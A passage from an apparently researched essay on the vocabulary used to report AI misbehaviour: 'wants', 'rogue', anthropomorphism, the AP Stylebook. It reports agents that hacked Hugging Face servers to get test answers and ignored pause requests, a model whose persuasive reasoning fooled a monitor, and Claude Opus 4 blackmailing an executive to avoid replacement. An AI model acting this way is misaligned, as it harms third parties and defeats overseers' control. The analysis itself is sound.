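In the post that Hurley reproduces, Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading" but said the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" that showed the need for far better testing and isolation. The technologist Sriram Krishnan recommended Patel's timeline but objected that the agents were not civilizations and had no desires. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, by asking safety researchers to stop using "loaded language" such as "suicide"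 and "self-sacrificing".

The sacrifices were real but limited. Bregman (2026), a popular historian who summarised Patel's essay the next day, explains that some agents planted programs to find out what the grader looked at, knowing that they would lose their own score. One wrote that it was "altruistic to do it". These agents gave up a test result, which is far less than "suicide" suggests. Reporters should still mention the behaviour, because a security team that expects every agent to look after its own score will be unprepared for agents that help one another.

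The word "civilization" is least useful for predicting what such agents will do next. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) observes that Patel's account was compelling because people could understand it, and that ancient civilizations are best known for conquering. OpenAI describes a much less united group. Agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part. One proposed sending a polite email to the owner of some data, but another vetoed it as going too far.

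Patel's language does not seem to have kept Bregman from learning the facts. The summary used "society" and "huge conspiracy", but also reported that the agents were trying to pass a test and that the strict grader they feared did not exist. Bregman writes for a living, so other readers may have remembered less. Nobody appears to have tested what ordinary readers learned from the essay, or whether a drier version would have taught them more.

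Hurley found that people's employers did not explain which side of the dispute they took. Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin, who warned against too little anthropomorphism, both work at Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, insists that the technology is a tool, while a researcher who posts as roon argues that picturing "guys living in computers" will prepare people better for the future.

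### Opinion, policy and blame

The journalist Taylor Lorenz's reply to the exchange concerned public opinion and policy. Polls showed little sign of a sudden change in opinion by late September. Wording could affect policy more, because far fewer people decide it. A legislator who believes that machines rebelled may want to limit how capable they become, while one who believes that a company failed to secure a test may want rules on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI took both kinds of measure, tightening its isolation and monitoring and putting its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

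In a New York Times essay of 1 October, Leif Weatherby attributed the panic about out-of-control AI to the way AI researchers think and talk. These incidents only partly support his argument. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" in its first disclosure, and wrote in its August report that one agent "forgot its initial qualms" and that others "walked away". But some of the language came from journalists and commentators. The word "rogue" is not in the first disclosure, and Patel chose the word "civilization".

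In a column for Columbia Journalism Review on 22 October, Anika Collier Navaroli compared the agents to a young relative. On holiday, the child had worked out that the hotel's Wi-Fi password was a surname and a room number, and had started playing a game on an iPad. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment" or become superintelligent.

The joke counters the grander claims, but it makes the incidents sound harmless. The child used a connection that the hotel provides for its guests, whereas the agents used other people's credentials to enter a company's servers. The joke also compares the agents to a human being, to whom Navaroli attributes "a ton of motivation". The column is more convincing about accountability, arguing that journalists who borrow companies' human-like terms for their products help to hide the flaws that people designed into those products.

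Matthew Kenney made the same argument about blame in an X post that Hurley quotes. Kenney wrote that human-like language shifts blame "from the company to some abstract entity", and summed up the incident as "OpenAI built a system that hacked HF". That summary describes the system as the hacker but still makes it very clear that the system was OpenAI's.

### What milder words left out

Contraptions, Venkatesh Rao's newsletter, describes two extreme readings of the Hugging Face incident. In one, a machine civilization broke out. In the other, an irresponsible company ran a badly isolated test and had an ordinary security failure. The second reading can be described with almost no human words for the AI. It is correct about much of what went wrong, but it leaves out something shown in the companies' own early statements.

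The title of OpenAI's first disclosure, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", did not indicate that OpenAI's models were the intruders. The text did, but it also described the models as pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal". A month later, OpenAI reported that some agents had abandoned their assigned goals. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* said that the company had first understood the incident primarily as a security issue, and had since learned that the models were "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

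Anthropic's view changed in the same direction. In July it said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude "believed" the systems it attacked were part of the simulation. By September its researchers had edited the text of the incident to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, and rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through. The model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous.

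Anthropic now describes the behaviour as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and says it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. "Believed" is a mental verb, and here it made an AI system look better than it deserved. Critics who expect mental verbs only to frighten people would have missed the error. Anthropic corrected it by doing experiments and choosing words that fitted the results, though it still used human terms, since "reckless" is at least as human as "believed".

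A purely technical account would also leave out how differently the agents behaved in the same faulty environment. Several of OpenAI's agents read the message board and declined to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". The poor isolation made the attack possible, but it cannot explain why some agents carried it out and others refused. The research model that stopped its attack is only partly reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

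The outside investigators did not find that the headlines had exaggerated how serious the incident was. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, called it "far more severe than I expected", according to Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", because agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". A news report that mentioned only a misconfigured test would give readers no reason to expect a similar incident once the configuration was fixed.

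Anthropic's later tests suggest that the problem has outlasted the configuration. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also checked whether its new monitoring software would have caught the original incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, classed a real attack by Claude Mythos 5 as harmless because the model had described its surroundings so persuasively as a simulation.

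## What it means to say that an AI "wants" something

On 23 September 2026 the Associated Press (AP) posted a reminder from its Stylebook, a usage guide that many newsrooms follow: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." Employees of three AI companies objected within days, and *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown Because the Associated Press Stylebook Clarifies* (Landymore, 2026) collects their replies. Part of the disagreement is about words such as "want", which has several meanings. An AI system could want something in one sense but not in the others.

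The AP had already taken this position in August 2023, when Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* announced advice to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics. The reason, according to the Stylebook's entry on artificial intelligence (reproduced in AP Stylebook's *AI*), is that the systems are not conscious and have no thoughts or feelings, though their responses can suggest otherwise. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the AP told journalists to instead report a system's function and performance, name its makers and say whom it may affect.

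That advice is useful whatever one believes about machine minds. But a reporter could follow all of it and still leave readers unsure whether an agent that deleted a database would do it again, which is often what writers use "wants" to convey.

Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that AI systems "clearly think and understand", and that any definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems. This is a strong argument about ability, but it gives little reason to think AI systems have desires, since a proof can be correct whether or not its author wanted to find it. In the remarks Landymore quotes, Ball does not defend "feel" or "want".

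Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind pointed out that people often use mental words without meaning them literally. His example was an AP film review that described Optimus Prime, a robot in the *Transformers* films, as mourning and loving. Filmgoers know that Optimus Prime is invented, but some people do believe that chatbots have minds. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. A journalist who writes that a chatbot "wants" something therefore can't assume that every reader will take it as a figure of speech.

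The AP also uses some of these words. Its guide says that some algorithms "try to predict" which posts a person wants to see, and refers to how ChatGPT "reaches conclusions". Readers would understand "try" as a description of what the software is for, and few would think that a social media algorithm makes an effort.

### Three senses of "wants"

"The agent wanted to finish the task" can mean any of the following:

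- **A felt desire.** The agent has an experience of wanting, as a thirsty person craves water.
- **A guiding state.** Something inside the agent represents the finished task and steers its actions towards it.
- **A pattern of behaviour.** The agent steadily does what something with that desire would do, such as trying another route when the first is blocked.

These claims need different evidence. Researchers have to watch the system in many situations to establish a pattern of behaviour. To find a guiding state, they have to look inside the system, change what they find and see whether the behaviour changes too. Anthropic's researchers did this with internal activity associated with desperation, and the model cheated more when they strengthened it. Researchers have no agreed test for a felt desire.

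In people the three usually occur together, so one word is enough, but they can also occur separately. Shevlin gives the example of a colleague who regularly buys lottery tickets. We say this person wants to win, and that remains true while they are thinking about lunch and feel no longing.

If the AP is right that AI systems are not conscious, they have no felt desires. They could still have states that guide their behaviour, and that behaviour could certainly still have a pattern. The AP groups "feel" with three other verbs, but "feel" is about experience in a way that the others may not be.

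### "Just" predicting text

Some critics deny that AI has understanding or intentions, as well as feelings. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji write that generative AI "does not (and cannot) feel, understand, or intend anything", and describe language models as probabilistic models. Such critics usually argue that a program that just predicts the next word needs no psychological explanation. Opponents call this argument "justaism" because it relies so heavily on the word "just".

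Shevlin replies with an idea from David Marr, a scientist who studied vision. Marr held that we can describe an information-processing system at three levels: its purpose, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Human skin, for instance, helps monitor whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The procedure compares signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive nerves, and the physical parts are those nerves and the brain regions they lead to. All three descriptions are true at once. If a complete description of the mechanism ruled out desires, it would rule out human desires too.

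This removes one argument against machine desires but is not evidence for them. The mechanism also matters more for some mental words than for others. About 4% of people report little or no mental imagery, yet they do well on tasks such as mentally rotating an object. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of it, because "imagery" refers to a particular way of doing them. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep" and includes nausea among them. "Belief" and "desire" are relatively "shallow", since we apply them mainly based on what somebody does.

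If that is right, a reporter is more justified in writing that a model "wanted" an answer than that it "suffered" when it did not get one.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that asking whether a computer can think was no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aircraft fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers learn nothing from this difference in usage. Shevlin largely accepts the comparison but thinks the everyday words still matter, because someone who asks whether their AI companion understands them would not be satisfied with a technical report.

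### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we assume it has certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them.

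A player can predict many of a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. Nobody can work out the program's next move from the voltages in its chips, and working it out from the code would take far too long. On a simplified version of Dennett's view, to have a desire is just to be a system whose behaviour people can usefully explain by taking this stance. Dennett denied that this made desires a convenient fiction, arguing that the stance works because it picks out real patterns.

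In the 1970s Dennett recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But no line of the program contained such a rule, and no internal state matching the description guided its play. The habit came from many smaller parts working together.

Under the stance, we can say that a system "wants" something only where this predicts its behavior well, and that depends on what we say it wants. Saying that OpenAI's agents wanted to be free would not have helped a security team much, because the team would have expected them to get out and stay out. It would have been more useful to say that the agents wanted the answers to their test. The team would then have expected them to go wherever the answers might be, which is how they ended up in Hugging Face's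 servers.

Anthropic's blackmail study allows a similar check. If GPT-4.1 had wanted above all to survive, it should have made threats whenever it faced replacement, but it never did so when there was no conflicting goal. "Wanted to avoid being shut down" is therefore a poor description of GPT-4.1. The phrase fits Claude Opus 4 better, since that model usually made threats even without an assigned goal, though other causes are possible.

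People can also easily find a desire that fits a system's behaviour after the event, so the intentional stance is only informative if they say what the system wants before they see what it does.

### A queen and an unfinished task

A traditional chess program gives each piece a value, looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the one that leads to the best score. A queen is usually worth nine points and a bishop three. Suppose that a bishop attacks the program's queen:

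| Move | What follows | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Move the queen to safety | Neither side loses a piece | 0 |
| Leave the queen and capture the bishop afterwards | The program loses nine points and gains three | −6 |
| Leave the queen and attack the king | Checkmate two moves later | The program wins |

If only the first two moves are available, the program saves its queen, as someone told that it "wants to protect its queen" would expect. If the third is also available, the program gives the queen up, which would surprise that person. Someone told that it "wants to win" would predict correctly in both cases.

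But even "it wants to win" is accurate only as a description of how the program chooses moves. A person who badly wanted to win might also distract the opponent or object when somebody tried to end the game early. The program does neither, because it can only choose moves.

An AI agent can do much more. Imagine that a company tells an agent to delete duplicate customer records. Halfway through, an employee types "stop", and the agent carries on. (Something similar happened in one of the tests by Lynch and colleagues, where GPT-5.5 warned investors after the founder had told it to stop acting.) A headline writer might say that the agent "wanted to finish the job". There are at least four possible explanations:

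1. A long command was running, and the agent had not yet received the message.
2. The conversation had grown so long that the surrounding software cut the message out.
3. The agent took "stop" to apply to one batch of records.
4. Something in the model represented the finished job and outweighed the instruction.

The records disappear in all four cases, but what happens next differs. In the first two, the agent would stop once the message reached it. In the third, a clearer message should be enough to stop it. In the fourth, if the employee cancelled the agent's password, the agent might look for another one.

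Only the fourth involves a desire in the sense of a guiding state. Engineers could tell the cases apart by checking when the message arrived, repeating it in plainer words, and then running the task many times with the agent's access removed. If the agent usually searched for another password, "wanted to finish" would be a fair summary, and "failed to process a stop command" would mislead readers by suggesting a malfunction rather than persistence. If the agent stopped as soon as it read the message, "wanted" would be misleading.

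A reader who learns that a system "wants" something may expect all of the following:

| Expectation | Chess program and its queen | Agent and its task |
|---|---|---|
| It normally acts to get what it wants | Right, unless losing the queen helps it win | Right |
| It tries another way when blocked | Right, but only on the board | Depends on the cause |
| It resists attempts to switch it off | Wrong | Depends on the cause |
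| It feels bad if it fails | No evidence | No evidence |

The agent's two uncertain rows are the ones that matter for safety, and we can't resolve them from one story about one agent. The word "wants" was harmless in newspaper stories about chess programs because hardly anyone expected the programs to act outside the game.

### Desires of a character

In 2023, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed another way to read a chatbot's apparent desires, comparing the model to someone playing a role. People can then talk about what the character wants, as they do with a character in a play, without supposing that the model wants anything. Shevlin notes that Shanahan and colleagues offered this as a helpful way of thinking, not as proof that models have no mental states.

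The account works well for claims that are plainly false. In one experiment, Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine business in its offices. The model wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". It was producing what a human shopkeeper might say, not following a hidden plan.

Journalists can make serious mistakes if they overlook this. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* describes what happened after Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced a post that began "I deeply regret an incident". Reuters had asked xAI for comment and received only its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Its journalists apparently took Grok's post for a fuller company statement and used it in their story and headline, which Reuters later amended. Other outlets adapted the story, and The Guardian reported that xAI was working to improve its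 systems. This made the company appear to be taking responsibility, though no one there had said it was working on improvements.

If a model's aims belong to a character, they should change when the character does. Some evidence supports this. Kutasov and colleagues found that a Claude model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

The problem with comparing a language model to an actor is that an actor has real intentions. We can explain why Hamlet sounds angry by saying that the actor means to portray anger. If a language model is acting but has no intentions, it is hard to say what sustains the performance. Shanahan and colleagues recognised this problem themselves.

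One answer is that the intentions belong to the people who wrote the training text. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The story can make sense even though nobody planned it. This seems to describe early models well, since they drifted from one voice to another. It is less convincing for models that developers have trained to keep a steady personality, and that search the web, use tools and work with other agents over long periods.

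Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the related idea that models, like printing presses or photocopiers, pass on information without creating any. They argue that even new text might inherit its meaning from human writing, but that models which refer to new things pose a separate problem. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, notes that people ask questions because they want to know something, and considers what reason, if any, a model has for producing its words.

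Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the most skeptical position. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Even if they are right, agents are no safer. The OpenAI agent that took "GO" as permission still ran its code on Hugging Face's system, even if "GO" had no literal meaning.

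### Wanting by degrees

Shevlin prefers a third position, that language models are "minimal cognitive agents", which may have real but limited beliefs and desires, and perhaps little else. On this view, researchers would ask how belief-like a system's states are, rather than whether it has beliefs. They would consider, for example, whether the states respond to evidence, whether the system can combine them to reach new conclusions, and how much feeling comes with them.

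Human beliefs already vary in these ways. People hold political convictions with strong feeling for decades, but forget within hours where they put their glasses. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but typically cannot say who made the switch or why. Some philosophers therefore treat the delusion as halfway between believing and imagining.

On such a scale, a chess program has states that guide its play but are useless for anything else. A language model's states cover almost every subject people write about, and an agent can act on them. But many of these states last only as long as one conversation, and nobody has shown that a model feels distress or joy over its convictions, as people do. The model that promised to wear a blazer would score low on another measure, which is whether a stated intention leads to any action.

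In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question into whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. On the first, they argue that models meet key conditions set by each of the main theories of representation, drawing partly on research into models' inner workings. This supports the idea that something inside a model could guide action, but representation alone is not enough for a desire, since a map also represents things and has no aims.

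Some theories of the mind don't treat having beliefs and desires as a matter of degree. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are particular structures in the head, so a system could behave exactly as though it had them and still lack them. Other researchers define belief by human quirks, such as the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and a language model would probably not meet that definition. Shevlin answers that the right definition depends on what one is studying. For example, insects and vertebrates detect light with different kinds of cell. Someone who studies vertebrate vision can leave insects out, but someone who studies vision in general has to include them.

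This is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it doesn't help a reporter decide what to write. Readers can't tell from the word "wants" how much wanting the writer has in mind. The separate measures are more useful than the general label. A reporter could write, "The agent kept pursuing the goal in 18 of 20 runs, even after losing its password." Readers would then know how robust the behaviour was and could decide for themselves whether to call it wanting.

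### Wishful names and technical excuses

AI researchers have argued about their own vocabulary for 50 years. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope the parts of a program do. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved. McDermott suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether anybody could still be convinced that it understood something.

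The name of the field may have had a similar effect. In 1956 two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, preferred "complex information processing". Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) quotes a post arguing that this duller name would have led to fewer myths.

McDermott's test is still useful, and a human word can pass it. If Anthropic's researchers had called their pattern of activity "pattern 34" instead of "desperation", strengthening it would still have made the model cheat more, so the finding does not depend on the name. Whether "desperation" is the right name depends on what else the pattern does. For example, a more neutral name would be better if the pattern also increased cheating on easy tasks with no pressure.

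*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) criticizes a practice it calls "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". An expert uses a word that has a narrow technical meaning, the public hears the richer everyday one, and the expert can retreat to the technical meaning if anyone objects. According to the paper, this can happen without the expert intending it, because different audiences understand the same word differently, and companies, universities and newsrooms all benefit from the more exciting meaning.

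Their clearest case is "reasoning". An influential paper on "chain of thought", a technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says that the technique "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". "Agent" is similar. Its technical meaning is modest, but Google tells the public that its agents pursue goals and have some autonomy to make decisions. According to Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, the AP's guide now has an entry that describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, and advises journalists to explain the specific use.

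The accusation does not fit everybody who uses mental words. Ball insisted on the ordinary meaning rather than retreating to a technical one. Shevlin's reply to the AP is closer to what LaCroix and colleagues describe, because Shevlin defended mental words on the ground that speakers need not mean them literally. In a paper, however, Shevlin argues that some of them may be literally true. Anthropic took a different approach, running experiments and withdrawing its claim about what Claude had "believed".

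The definition of glosslighting may also cover too much, because glosslighting can be unintentional. "Memory" and "virus" have technical meanings in computing and older everyday ones, yet few people believe that a laptop remembers things as a person does. A word only does harm if its audience draws false conclusions from it. LaCroix and colleagues argue that this is foreseeable for AI, but they analyzed the words and did not test readers. In their experiments, Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording in general had little immediate effect.

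Their deflating description of an agent has a weakness too. They say an "agentic" system is simply a loop that generates text, uses tools and repeats until it meets a stopping condition, and that repeated calls to the model create the appearance of initiative. All of that can be true of the agent with the customer records, but nobody could tell from this description whether the agent would stop when told to, or look for a new password when it lost the old one.

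Dijkstra's 1985 objection to human terms avoids this problem because it does not depend on what machines can do. As Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) summarise it in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, writers who use such terms lose control over what else the words suggest. Researchers may be losing more of that control. The share of abstracts of papers on language models with at least one human-like sentence, by Ibrahim and Cheng's measure, rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. Ibrahim and Cheng do not want to abolish thinking about models in human terms, which has led to useful techniques such as chain of thought, but they worry that it stops researchers from noticing alternatives.

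### What readers hear

A journalist who writes "the agent wanted to finish the task" may mean only that it kept going and worked around obstacles. If the records of the incident support that, the sentence is accurate in the sense the writer intended. A reader may still picture a machine that longs to finish the task and resents interruption. Philosophers can distinguish these meanings, but finding out which one readers take requires studying readers.

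An experiment could test which of these meanings readers take from "wanted". Researchers could give some people a report saying that an agent "wanted to finish the task", and others the same report with "kept working on the task after an employee told it to stop". They could then ask everybody three questions: whether the agent would look for another way if it lost its access (the pattern), whether something in the software kept track of the goal (the guiding state), and whether the agent would feel frustrated if it failed (the felt desire). Nobody appears to have run this experiment on news reports, though Chen and colleagues found that a short video about AI companions led people to credit language models with more intentions and memory.

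The answers would help settle what newsrooms should do. If "wanted" mainly changed answers to the first question, and the agent really did look for other ways in, banning the word would remove useful information. If it mainly changed answers to the third, the AP would have good reason for its rule even if Ball is right about thinking and understanding. The rule would change few articles either way, since mental verbs are fairly uncommon in AI news, as Draisey reported. It would matter most in stories about agents that ignore instructions. Bender and Inie propose substitutes that assign agency only to people, and in these stories such wording has to convey that the software kept going after a person told it to stop.

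## Other vocabularies for reporting what AI systems do

Writers who give up words like "wants" and "blackmailed" need replacements. Proposals range from renaming the technology to adding the prefix "quasi-" to mental words. Anthropic's blackmail test is a good case for trying them out because the system did something harmful that nobody had asked it to do, and much AI safety news is about such behavior.

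Each vocabulary has to convey the same result. In the version of the test that gave Claude Opus 4 no goal, the model threatened in 86 of 100 runs to reveal a fictional executive's affair unless the executive cancelled the model's replacement. A newspaper might write:

> In 86 of 100 runs of a test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace it.

This takes 30 words and is easy to follow. But "blackmailed" implies an intention, and most of the proposals try to avoid that.

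### Replacing the human words

The most detailed proposal is to replace human words altogether. Inie, Zukerman and Bender set out eight categories of human-like wording in the journal First Monday in 2026, up from the four in Inie and colleagues' earlier experiment on trust. Glessmer, in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'*, summarises the paper, and Bender and Inie turned its categories into a guide for everyday writing. These are some of the substitutions:

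| Category | Human-like wording | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| Products of thinking | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles | None |
| Communication | answer | output |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | tutor | A description of the tool and its function |
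| Names and pronouns | Claude | Anthropic's conversation simulator |
| Biology | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

Bender and Inie offer no substitutes for emotion words because they think computers have no emotions to describe. They count less obvious words too, such as "coax" in a sentence about a user having to coax a chatbot into producing something.

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) explain the principle behind the list. They say writers should describe what people use a system to do, not what it is capable of, and so call a model "good for" a task rather than "good at" it. According to Glessmer, the First Monday paper also warns that people who overestimate a system in one area may overestimate it in others. For example, someone who sees that a chatbot writes well may assume it also gives good health advice.

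The guide's substitutions would turn the blackmail report into something like this:

> Anthropic's researchers connected their conversation simulator, Claude Opus 4, to the email of an invented company. In 86 of 100 runs, they obtained output in the form of a threat to reveal an executive's affair unless the executive cancelled the plan to replace the software.

Many readers would not know what a conversation simulator is, and "AI agent" is even harder to replace. The guide suggests "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". Bender and Inie admit that some of their phrases are clunky and longer than the originals, but they think people benefit from stopping to consider what a system does. They also expect odd phrases to become normal with use. That may be true, but until then a reporter has to use part of a short article to explain the phrases.

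"Unverified software manipulator" is also a loaded term, because "unverified" is a criticism. Bender and Inie say they like the phrase partly for its "suitably gross acronym". The criticism would be fair for the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, but a term that includes a criticism suits an opinion column better than a news report.

A more serious difficulty is that the substitutes assume a user with a purpose. "The students used ChatGPT" works because the students wanted help. Nobody used Claude to blackmail anyone, and "they obtained output in the form of a threat" makes it sound as if the researchers had requested one. The guide also replaces "goal" with "success condition", but people normally set a success condition in advance, and the researchers had set none. "Good for" can't describe a model that is good at breaking into servers when nobody wants to use it for that.

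Bender and Inie's rules still let writers report such behaviour, because writers can choose a verb that implies less agency instead of making a person the doer. "Anthropic's software produced threats that nobody had requested" follows that advice. It names the company, attributes no thoughts to the software and includes the most important fact, that nobody had requested the threats.

The guide also replaces "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement by a chatbot, with "undesirable output". Bender and Inie reason that the software produces good and bad text in the same way, and that only people can tell the difference. But the phrase doesn't tell newspaper readers that the output is false, and "false output" would do so at no extra length. "Undesirable output" would also badly understate what happened in the blackmail test, because it covers a rude reply or a wrong date as well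 as a threat to expose somebody's affair, though Bender and Inie do not suggest using it for threats.

### Naming the maker, the task and the result

One substitute phrase in the First Monday paper is "Data is used in setting model weights." Weights are the numbers inside a model that developers adjust during training. The phrase avoids the image of a model eating data, but its passive verb leaves out the people it should reveal, those who took the data and trained the model. A writer who stops presenting the machine as the actor has to name someone else, as in "The company used the data to set the model's weights."

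Brookings makes this its main rule, though it is writing for legislators and government agencies rather than reporters. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", it argues, a law should specify which contractor runs the face-matching software, which developer trained it, on what data, and how close a match has to be. Brookings would keep "decide" for people and institutions whose choices have legal or practical effects, and would say that systems "detect", "classify", "score" or "rank".

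Brookings also explains that this kind of wording lets a government check whether a supplier has delivered the system it ordered. The government can do this if the order specifies the type of images, the required accuracy and the acceptable error rate, but not if it just asks for a system that can "see an apple".

Davis, writing in the news trade magazine Editor and Publisher, also calls for a new vocabulary. Davis objects to attributing human intentions, motivations and emotions to machines. Bender and Inie's objection is broader, because it also covers words such as "answer" and "assisted", which need not imply any of the three.

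In operational wording, the blackmail report might read:

> Anthropic configured its model Claude Opus 4 to process and send email for an invented company without human approval. In 86 of 100 runs, the model generated a threat to reveal an executive's affair unless the executive cancelled the model's replacement.

This version is about as long as the one built from Bender and Inie's guide, but it has no unfamiliar terms. It also includes the detail "without human approval", which could prompt a company to check its own agent's emails before they go out.

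Brookings' list of verbs suits systems that sort and score things, but none of the verbs describes an agent that sends a threat, deletes a database or installs a malicious package. "Generated" is accurate for text, but it does not convey that the message went to anyone.

The rule about "decide" also works better for some systems than for others. When face-matching software rejects a traveller, an official or agency has decided to rely on it. In the blackmail test, no person decided that the model should threaten the executive. A reporter who insists on finding a human decision may settle on the decision to run the test, which would make the threat look planned. The best defence of the rule is that people had made other decisions worth reporting, such as letting the model send email unsupervised. A report can name those decisions and still say that no person chose the threat.

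Reporters also have less access to information than legislators do. Brookings acknowledges that companies may keep details of their systems secret, and suggests that laws could require them to document their training data and test results. Journalists cannot require this, and they can often name the company and the result but not the data or the settings.

### Technical terms with human words inside

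Researchers have their own terms for bad behaviour by AI systems, and these can sound more careful than "blackmail" or "rogue". "Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's agents did something like this when they cheated to get the answers to their test. Reward hacking usually doesn't involve breaking into a computer, although it did in the Hugging Face case. A newspaper reader could easily think that it always does.

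The term would not fit the blackmail test, in which the model had no score to raise. Researchers would call the threat a "misaligned action", and Anthropic named its study *Agentic Misalignment*:

> Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for agentic misalignment in a simulated company. The model took misaligned actions in 86 of 100 runs where it faced replacement.

This version is the shortest, at 27 words, but it leaves out what the model did, so a reader could not tell whether the model made a threat or chose an attachment badly.

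Human-like terms also remain in use. LaCroix and colleagues point out that "alignment" suggests moral harmony between a system and society, while developers usually measure it in much narrower ways, such as how well outputs match people's stated preferences. The meaning of "hallucination" has been even less settled. In 1982 it described a text-processing program getting its analysis completely wrong without any sign of a problem. Image researchers later used the word approvingly for invented detail that could be useful.

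LaCroix and colleagues also observe that programmers would once have called unintended behaviour a bug. The word is familiar and does not suggest a mind, but for a language model it would mislead readers about how the problem is fixed. A programmer can often find the faulty line of code behind a bug and correct it. Claude's threats came from training, so there was no single line to correct, and Anthropic reduced them in later models by changing the training.

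Technical terms are useful to specialists because they group behaviours that may have a common cause. Blackmail and leaking secrets look different but could both result from the same gap in training. A news report can also show this connection if it describes the behaviour first and then adds that researchers call it misalignment.

### "Quasi-desires" and "acted as if"

Another approach keeps the mental words but marks them. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make people more likely to see these systems as more human than they are. Writers still needed a way to describe behaviour that such words predict well.

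The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes chatbots as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if people can make sense of its behaviour by interpreting it as having that desire. This is the test from the simplified version of Dennett's view, but Chalmers does not claim that a system which passes it really has the desire. A newspaper would be more likely to use everyday words for the same idea:

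> In a test set at a fictional company, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 acted as if it wanted to avoid replacement. In 86 of 100 runs, it threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless the executive cancelled the plan to replace it.

The phrase "acted as if it wanted to avoid replacement" is clear, and it may help readers predict behavior beyond a single threat. For example, the model might also copy itself elsewhere or plead with somebody in charge. Those predictions could be wrong, however, and the phrase would then have misled readers about the model's motive despite the cautious "as if." It would also be a poor description of GPT-4.1, which made no threats in the same situation.

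Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the new "quasi-" terms apply to too much. Chalmers calls quasi-desires "cheap" and grants that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. By the same test, ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, had a quasi-desire to learn more about its users. Congdon thinks ELIZA and a modern language model differ in kind, and "quasi-" can't express that difference.

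Saying that a system "behaves as if" it wants something claims little about the system, which is mostly an advantage for a reporter. A story about a test has to say what the system tended to do, and the reporter couldn't write it if they first had to settle whether the system has a mind. Such a description can be true and useful even for a simple machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that behaves as if it wants to cover the whole floor.

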